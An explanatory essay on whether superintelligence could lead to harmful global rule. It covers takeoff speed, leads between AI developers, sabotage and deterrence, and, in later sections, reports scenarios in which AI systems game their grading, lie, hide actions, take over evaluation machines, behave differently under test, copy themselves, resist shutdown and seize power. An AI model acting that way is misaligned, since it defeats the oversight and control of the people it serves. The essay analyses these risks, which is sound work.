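# Could a technological singularity lead to harmful global rule? The argument, its premises and the case against expecting it

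## What exactly is the claim, and what would have to be true?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines smarter than people, advances too fast for people to predict or steer. Most accounts centre on superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some writers worry that a superintelligent system, or a few people in command of one, might impose a harmful global order, meaning a worldwide system of rule that does serious harm and is not accountable to the people it governs. In the bleakest version of this worry, nobody could ever end that rule.

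That worry depends on much more than a singularity. Even if AI improves explosively, several rival powers could share the results, a benign authority could rule, or a tyranny could collapse within a generation. The meaning of "singularity" has also changed since the 1950s, and some of its current meanings give the worry almost no support.

### How the idea developed

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity stops being well defined, often because it grows without limit. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation in which accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without giving a mechanism or mentioning intelligent machines.

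The fear of such machines has a separate origin. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage from 1951 in which Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing imagined keeping it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The famous argument takes up only a few sentences, and it unpacks like this:

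1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first one. It can therefore design something better than the best that people can design, and so better than itself.
5. The same holds for its successor, and for the successor's successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

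Good left the fourth step implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out decades later. The argument includes no timescale and no figure for how much each generation of machines improves on the last. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

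Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that acceleration without it would bring only a glut of technical riches. He saw four routes to such intelligence (AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improved biology) and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think governments could prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban would only leave the technology to somebody else.

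Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with numbered premises. He distinguished three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. His "core" sense lies between these and means Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not either becomes infinite.

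Speed alone gives the simplest example of a singularity in the strict sense. Suppose AI systems as capable as human engineers take two years to design hardware that runs them twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers grants, but he sees no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

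His main argument has three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI before long, since blind evolution produced human intelligence and deliberate engineering should be able to do the same. The second is that if there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, since engineers can usually improve a method such as machine learning once it works. The third, which he supports with Good's argument, is that if there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will soon follow. He pictures superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will or active prevention that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

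Chalmers regards the proportionality thesis as the most crucial assumption. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. Chalmers illustrates how the thesis could fail with a series in which a 10% gain yields only 5% at the next step, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then levels off at about 21%, and no explosion occurs however long the process runs. Good's reasoning cannot settle which series real AI research resembles more. Answering that question takes evidence and models of self-improvement.

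A second limit is the timing, which matters more for the political argument. By "soon after" Chalmers officially means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. In *The singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers (2012) restated the claim that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless something specific stops them. A reader could accept every step and still expect a transition slow enough for rivals, voters and courts to respond.

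### What people meant by it in 2026

In 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. Not all of them meant Good's intelligence explosion, and probably none meant it in full.

Elon Musk posted as much in January and again in July. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes the reason he gave in July, that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This describes present ability in some fields, and a weaker version of it is true of calculators.

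Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares this with Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which describes a gradual change in which each new capability soon becomes routine, while people stay in control and daily life still seems normal. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book did much to popularise the word, meant an unmistakable break. Altman's claim is hard to disprove, because almost any new capability counts as a further sign of a singularity in his sense.

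Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who run the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, a transcript of a stage interview, Patrick Collison mentions having opened the event on "day 119 of the singularity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that Stripe had given its investors the same date in a letter. The newsletter ftav reprinted the key passage in *The silicon god delusion*. Stripe's leaders called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, and said that they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge rise in the rate at which people start new firms. They were using the term in the loose sense, or a weaker one.

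Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the claim closest to Good's. "The singularity is here," he told finance officials in Bangkok in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He described a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these improvements allow better AI. A Reuters account, carried in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), explains his "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control. That is a stronger claim than the loop he described, in which people still take part. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that in May he put the chance of an AI system training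 a more powerful successor with no human involved at roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Unless he changed his mind between May and October, he thinks that the singularity has started but that Good's loop has probably not yet begun.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Axios noted in August that no company had fully achieved it, and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, does not believe AI has reached the singularity by the definition he knows. Most of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. The 2026 announcements are decent evidence that insiders find progress startling, though some of those insiders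 sell the product. The announcements do not establish that AI improvement has begun to run by itself, which is where the argument about global rule usually starts.

### The singleton

The political half of the argument concerns what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

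A singleton need not be a world government. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine that works almost unnoticed in the background, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because those who follow it favour others who do. Conversely, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because it would then have an outside rival. A weak world parliament that any large state could defy would not qualify either. The term also doesn't imply that the order is harmful. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and Bostrom thinks some singletons would be good. A harmful global order would be a bad singleton if its control were firm enough.

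### The five premises

Good's mechanism and Bostrom's concept together give an argument with five premises. Each one takes the earlier ones as given.

1. AI passes from roughly human level to superintelligence in months or a few years. Writers call this passage a takeoff; one that lasts decades is slow.
2. While this happens, one actor (a company, a state, a small group or an AI system) is far ahead of everyone else.
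3. That lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world, and the holder turns it into actual rule.
4. The resulting rule does serious harm and does not answer to the governed.
5. The rule lasts. Rulers, institutions or values reach a state of lock-in, in which nobody can change them for a very long time.

The conclusion follows if all five premises hold, but the argument needs every one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about a 33% chance that all five do. At 50% each, the figure is about 3%. The premises are not independent, since a faster takeoff makes a wide lead more likely, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one without regard to the others and multiply the results.

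The step from the second premise to the third needs its own argument. Chalmers observes that an explosion in one capacity leads to an explosion in another only to the extent that the two are correlated, and he lists the capacity to take over the world among those people care about. An AI system could become vastly better at programming or mathematics without a matching gain in its ability to command armies, run supply chains or make populations comply.

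### Rule by AI and rule through AI

Nobody may end up controlling the superintelligence, so the argument has two versions, which differ in who rules. In one, an AI system rules and pursues aims that its makers did not intend. This version requires a failure of alignment, meaning that the system does not reliably do what the people in charge of it intend. Vinge largely assumed this failure, writing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on these risks, argued that an AI system could endanger people through indifference rather than hatred, because it may have other uses for the scarce resources they need to survive. Taken to its extreme, this would lead to extinction, whereas the argument here concerns people who are still alive and governed.

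In the other version, people rule through an AI system they control. Bostrom describes a state, an elite group or even an individual who gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. Vinge reports the engineer Eric Drexler's suggestion that governments with such technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

If alignment succeeds in making AI systems obedient, it would prevent rule by AI but give people who want to rule through AI their main tool. Evidence that alignment is going well should therefore lower a person's estimate for rule by AI, and it may raise their estimate for rule through AI. Someone who gives only a single overall probability for "AI tyranny" obscures these opposite effects.

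### Where the critics aim

Most of the criticism concerns the first premise. Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle have doubted that computation could reproduce human thought or understanding. Chalmers sets much of this aside by considering only what a system does. Many economists accept that AI may become very capable but deny that progress or growth would then explode, because the tasks that machines cannot easily take over would slow both. Some technologists expect physical experiments, chips, energy or the limits of present methods to determine the pace of progress.

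Critics who see the leading companies as closely matched, or who expect rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, reject the second premise. People who think that nuclear weapons and ordinary state power would survive a large gap in AI object to the third. Those who expect alignment to succeed under accountable institutions dispute the fourth, as do those who think a single world authority might govern well. Sceptics of the fifth premise note that past tyrannies ended.

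Another group accepts that harmful global rule is a real danger but considers the first premise, a rapid takeoff, unnecessary. They think slow, unspectacular progress in AI could also allow a harmful order to spread worldwide, so refuting the idea of a rapid takeoff would not be enough to dismiss the danger.

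## Could one company or country pull decisively ahead of all others?

Even in a rapid takeoff, a company or country would gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it got far ahead of all others and stayed there long enough to use its lead.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that the chance of one project pulling decisively ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far ahead the leading project is when it starts. If the takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader has a superintelligent system before the rival's takeoff has begun. It can use that system to stop the rival, and a singleton may follow. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, a three-month head start is trivial, and many projects will go through the takeoff at the same time.

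Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though Katja Grace, who summarised his reasoning for a reading group in *Superintelligence 6*, did not think his argument for this held. Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to produce a single winner, and thought a moderate one could produce one winner or several. The first premise of the argument about global rule allows for a takeoff of months or a few years, which is moderate in his terms. Accepting that premise therefore gives no particular reason to expect a single winner.

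### What a four-month lead is worth

The outcome in the middle case depends on the numbers. If some measure of AI ability normally doubles every four months, a leader who is four months ahead of a follower is one doubling ahead. Suppose the leader's AI systems then become good enough to take over its research, and its progress runs at ten times the normal pace.

1. The follower carries on at the normal pace. After four months it reaches the point where the leader's takeoff began.
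2. In those four months the leader makes 40 months of normal progress.
3. At one doubling every four months, that is ten doublings.
4. Ten doublings multiply the measure by 1,024, so the leader is about a thousand times ahead.

The follower then speeds up too. The gap stays at ten doublings while both run at the tenfold pace, and if the leader reaches some limit, the follower reaches it four months later. So the leader has a temporary advantage, which becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to hold the follower back.

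In general, the leader's multiple is 2 raised to the power of the speed-up times the lag, divided by the normal doubling time. Small changes in the inputs have enormous effects:

| Leader's pace | Multiple if the follower is four months behind | Multiple if the follower is one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 times normal | 8 | 1.7 |
| 10 times normal | 1,024 | 5.7 |
| 30 times normal | about 1 billion | about 180 |

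Nobody should take the billion literally. The calculation rests on several assumptions, and most of them favour the leader:

- Only the leader speeds up at first. If it sells access to its best systems, the follower can use them for its own research.
- The follower learns nothing from the leader, whether by theft, by hiring its staff or by studying its products.
- The leader reaches the tenfold pace at once and keeps it up for four months, without running short of chips, electricity or time for experiments.
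- The measure has something to do with power, which a gain in programming skill alone need not bring.

The assumption of a tenfold pace has support in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. To illustrate, they replay the years after 1925 at that speed. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

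History also gives a rough idea of how much a lead of 40 months of normal progress matters. As AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. That was a lead of slightly more than 40 months in the most powerful weapon of its time. It brought great influence but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The comparison is imperfect, since Washington had few bombs at first and did not attempt world conquest, but it suggests that a 40-month lead is less conclusive than "a thousand times ahead" sounds.

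The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set a more demanding standard in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He considered a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a lead of three years at the tenfold speed, or about four months at the hundredfold speed, could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Either lead equals roughly 30 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, so a four-month lead would fall far short at the tenfold speed. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and proposed an improved version.

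### How far apart the developers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used it in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Between January and late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months and 7 points.

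A lead can look different when measured in months than in points. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Progress comes in jumps, so how long ago a closed model first reached a follower's score is a poor guide to how long the follower will need to reach the current frontier.

The leading American companies are even closer together. In the same table, the best spring 2026 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all score between 155 and 160. The uncertainty range around each score is more than 10 points wide. Epoch also counted 17 changes of leader from February 2024 through June 2026, about one every seven weeks.

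Other measures broadly agree, though some suggest a wider gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, summarizing a *Foreign Policy* article, still put the best Chinese models only a few months behind the best American ones.

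A lag of four to eight months is short by the standards of past technologies. But if progress ran at ten times the normal pace, eight months would bring almost seven years' worth of normal progress. The figures also cover mostly models that companies have released, so a developer that kept its best system for its own research would be further ahead than they suggest. In a takeoff, it would have good reason to keep that system to itself.

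If anyone did pull decisively ahead, it might be a company. In CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. But a company's staff, data centres and power supply are all on some state's territory, and a government that noticed the company pulling ahead could take control of them and gain the lead itself.

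### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether progress stays in one place

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from unremarkable to unstoppable before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought this would be unlike almost everything known about innovation.

Hanson pointed out that no single village or firm ended up ruling everyone else after earlier jumps in the rate of growth, above all the arrival of farming and then of industry. The pioneers of industry also gained a smaller advantage over their neighbours than the first farmers had, because useful knowledge spread more easily. He expected a capable mind to need a huge stock of particular knowledge, which many groups would build up gradually and then trade or copy. A project that shared nothing would have to create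 all that knowledge alone, and would probably fall behind the projects that traded.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI system able to redesign itself could use each improvement to make further ones, whereas a firm that makes better tractors does not thereby get cleverer managers. He also pointed out that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, although their brains follow a broadly similar design. A few crucial insights might likewise let one project advance very far. Different AI designs might also be unable to exchange parts, in which case the trade that Hanson's argument relied on might never develop.

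AI's progress since then supports Hanson's view in one respect. It has come from vast amounts of data and computing power at several rival companies using similar methods, not from a few insights at an isolated project. But Yudkowsky's prediction is mainly about what happens once AI systems do the research themselves, so the close race so far is only modest evidence against it.

A book on AI and geopolitics edited by the historian Hal Brands contains a similar disagreement. According to the reviewer Amer Alnajar, Brands holds that American advantage is the "bedrock of stability" in an age of advanced AI. One contributor, Mark Leonard, predicts that AI will become a commodity and that any first-mover advantage will vanish. Alnajar objects that Brands applies his own claim that first movers are "eventually overtaken" only to America's rivals.

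A lead might also reinforce itself without any sudden leap. Wider use of a country's AI can pay for more hardware, and more hardware allows better AI. RAND, an American research institute, modelled this feedback in two competing economies to find when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. The model tracks how far the follower trails in the quality of its technology, how intensively it uses that technology, and its hardware capacity. If this feedback is strong enough, the diffusion Hanson describes can prevent a lasting lead only if it works faster.

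### Theft, copying and chips

Rivals can steal the files that make up a trained model, or use distillation, which means training their own model on a better one's answers, instead of waiting for knowledge to spread. Al Jazeera's *معركة الذكاء الاصطناعي* summarises a newspaper article in which Brands accuses China of systematically imitating American models and evading controls on chip exports.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. But he warns in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories greatly improve their security.

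In the worked example, suppose the follower can copy everything the leader does after a delay of four months. At the tenfold pace, it stays ten doublings behind. If AI also makes spying and copying ten times faster, the delay drops to 12 days and the gap returns to a single doubling. Kokotajlo states in the abstract of his post that the argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more. A leader could slow the leaks by withholding its best systems from customers, which would prevent distillation, but it would lose the revenue and would still have to guard against thieves.

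Nobody knows whether one company or country will pull decisively ahead. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people who prioritize staying at the frontier assume breakthroughs will compound and be hard to replicate, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

Hardware is much harder to copy than software. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that AI has made scarcity a source of power again. As Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) explains, they think progress now requires energy, critical minerals, advanced chips and capital on a massive scale. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes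 the United States and China as having opposite weaknesses. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals, while China has ample electricity and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips, for which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC remains irreplaceable.

This makes a sudden breakaway harder. An AI system that might rewrite its own code overnight still could not build a chip factory that quickly, and suppliers in several countries would each have some power over a leader that needed them. The same scarcity also holds back the followers. Colin Kahl, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, estimates that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. If a Chinese laboratory stole the best American model the day its developers finished it, American firms together could still run about seven times as many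 copies as Chinese firms could. No single American firm has all that capacity, though, so these figures are better evidence of a national lead than of a company's.

### Nuclear weapons

A country that can destroy its rival's cities does not have to obey that rival, however good the rival's AI is. Anyone who wanted to rule the world through a lead in AI would have to deal with several nuclear arsenals, including weapons on submarines at sea. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts debate whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors.

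Those who expect superintelligence to alter the nuclear balance imagine a system that tracks submarines, intercepts missiles or disrupts the chain of command. Nothing known rules this out. But the attacker would have to build sensors and interceptors in large numbers and trust them without a realistic test. Even if they stopped nineteen missiles out of twenty, the attacker could still lose a city. If the lead lasts only a few months, these problems look like a bigger obstacle to decisive advantage than the spread of ideas to rivals.

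Nuclear deterrence is a barrier to conquest, but it protects only the few states that have nuclear weapons. A leading company or country might dominate most other countries while leaving the nuclear powers alone. That would be grim for many people, but it would not be a singleton. Nuclear weapons also do not protect a country from a takeover by its own rulers.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

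Rivals could also act before anyone gets decisively ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a competitor's AI project if that project seemed to be heading for dominance. The methods range from tampering with a model during training to bombing the data centers where it is trained. The three called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every power expects this response, none should count on getting decisively ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the idea as part of a strategy that also includes nonproliferation and investment in American industry.

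American analysts have since discussed such attacks openly. In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS published a report on how the United States and China might gain or lose power as AGI develops (CNAS 2026). In it, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, considers what Washington could do if China developed AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. The article also mentions that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres.

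The threat might not work, because a government would have to detect the breakaway, believe what it sees and decide in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had happened ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

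Governments also misjudge their rivals. Minval Politika recounts that the US Air Force wrongly projected in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. A similar mistake could lead a state to start a war over a lead that does not exist. David Frelinger, speaking on the podcast for RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), warns that misunderstandings are especially likely here because the contest is all about expectations of the future.

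There is also some evidence against the psychology behind MAIM, which depends on frightened states striking first. Alnajar reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who reviews experiments and war games in Brands's book, concludes that fear is far less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to pre-emption. If she is right, a state that sees a rival pulling ahead may hesitate until it has lost the chance to strike.

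In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Brands argues that if Washington wants to slow frontier AI development, it must seriously pursue matching restraint from Beijing.

Even clumsy sabotage could make a big difference when the developers are so close. In the worked example, an attack that delayed the leader by four months just before its takeoff would erase its head start. The same attack would be much less likely to succeed a few months into the takeoff, because the leader would then have far better AI for defending its own systems and attacking everyone else's.

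## How could a lead in AI be turned into rule over the world?

A leader that no rival stops in time still has to use its better AI to get people to obey. Governments rule because soldiers, police, judges and officials carry out their orders and most other people comply. A company a thousand times ahead in AI research would command none of these people at first, so it would have to take over an existing state or build something that does a state's work. An AI system acting on its own would face the same problem, unless people gave it the power to decide.

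### How an AI system might seize power

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto on how AI might take over and how people could prevent it. He and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, published the lectures with an introduction by Wiblin. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth in the way that humans do today. Nobody, not even an American president, would have a better chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thinks many people could well die in the process, but he would regard the outcome as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survived.

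His explanation of why a computer program might attempt this starts with training. Developers reward AI systems for high scores, and Christiano thinks the resulting systems want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sketches how this could grow into a seizure of power, roughly as follows:

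1. A system faces a task so difficult that its best option is to take control of the grading.
2. The people in charge would undo this if they found out, so the system hides what it has done and may go on to compromise the whole company.
3. Authorities outside the company could still undo it, which gives the system a reason to extend its control to them.

On this account, a system could overthrow a government just to keep control of its own test scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation. This shows that AI agents can carry out the early steps without permission. But according to Christiano, the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely, so the incident provides little evidence about the later steps.

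*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines what Christiano fears could follow a worse incident of this kind. A swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that runs it and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Christiano expects such systems to have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, using drones and robots, and devising new weapons. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk for the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and says that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control.

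*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials, giving people instructions and operating existing robots or laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies running around the clock at the lower speed would put in as many hours of thinking as about 42 million people working 40 hours a week.

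However, a system can't guard a bridge or repair a power line by thinking alone. Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system. It would also depend on people to run the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that keep it going. If it overthrew a government before robots could do that work, and the engineers walked out, it would lose its electricity. An early attempt would therefore be very risky. The same dependence is a reason to expect that, if an early attempt succeeded, the system would keep many people alive and working for at least some years. The result might then be rule over humanity rather than extinction.

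### Why switching it off might not work

People could try to shut the system down. Christiano's second lecture covers the difficulties, which are mostly political. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he thinks an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. Suppose a government cut the power to several large data centres. The public could not easily tell whether AI had caused the trouble, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Any group that stood to lose from the shutdown could tell a plausible story, and a court might well order the government to restore the power.

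Competition makes a shutdown even harder. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that it is risky to stop using AI systems while other people, companies and countries keep using theirs. If a foreign power has already stolen the dangerous model, switching it off at home leaves the foreign copy running. Christiano considers a related situation one of the most likely routes to disaster, in which the United States concludes that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained important AI technology.

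A government might also notice the danger too late. Christiano points out that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a good test result may not show how a system will act once a ministry relies on it. He also describes a scenario in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and few governments could investigate, legislate and win a court case in that time.

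These are good reasons to expect a late and disorderly shutdown, but weaker reasons to expect a failed one. As long as the system runs in a few known buildings, armed police can enter and have the power cut, whatever the public believes is happening. The seizure argument therefore depends heavily on the system copying itself to places where nobody can find it or dares to switch it off. Running billions of copies would also take a large share of the world's advanced chips, and nearly all of these have owners who already use them for other work.

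In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate Shapira published, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan dismisses the whole scenario on similar grounds. He argues that AI has many competing players and that no single system can take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. This is a strong objection to a scenario in which a system must steal computing power to expand. It is weaker if customers all over the world have already installed the system and pay its bills because it is useful to them.

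The objection's point about multiple players is stronger. Other companies' AI systems could help find and fight the rogue one. They would be unreliable if similar training had given them similar faults, but even then they would have no obvious reason to help a competitor rule the world.

A system that cheats may also stop long before it threatens a government. thezvi suggests that it might stop seeking control once it gets its reward, hold back because of the risks, or expose itself while people can still repair the damage. He also suspects that many listeners do not believe such an incident could escalate. Their doubt is reasonable, since no AI system has yet gone from controlling some of a company's computers to controlling the company, let alone a state.

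### How people might hand power over

An AI system would not need to seize power if people handed their decisions over to it. In November 2026 several AI companies disagreed publicly about this possibility, known as handover. Sam Altman said that if curing cancer requires people to lose all agency and control over the future, it is "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times article *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

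Three days later, Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, named Anthropic as the company many took to be the target. Her unnamed sources said many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should make some decisions in place of humans. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the Axios report described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago describing a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

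Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints much of his post. Advocates of autocracy have claimed since antiquity that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but argued that a society should not give up self-determination even if it were true. He said the same reasoning "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished this from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours.

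Unnamed sources and an old slide are weak evidence of what a company plans, and Anthropic's rivals benefit from the story. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, reports that people familiar with discussions at Anthropic still called the belief common there. The Straits Times reports that Amodei predicted in late 2024 that AI systems would become leaders and give orders to people as well as to other AI. But predicting this is not recommending it, and his remark in February 2026 that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI is consistent with the distinction he drew in November.

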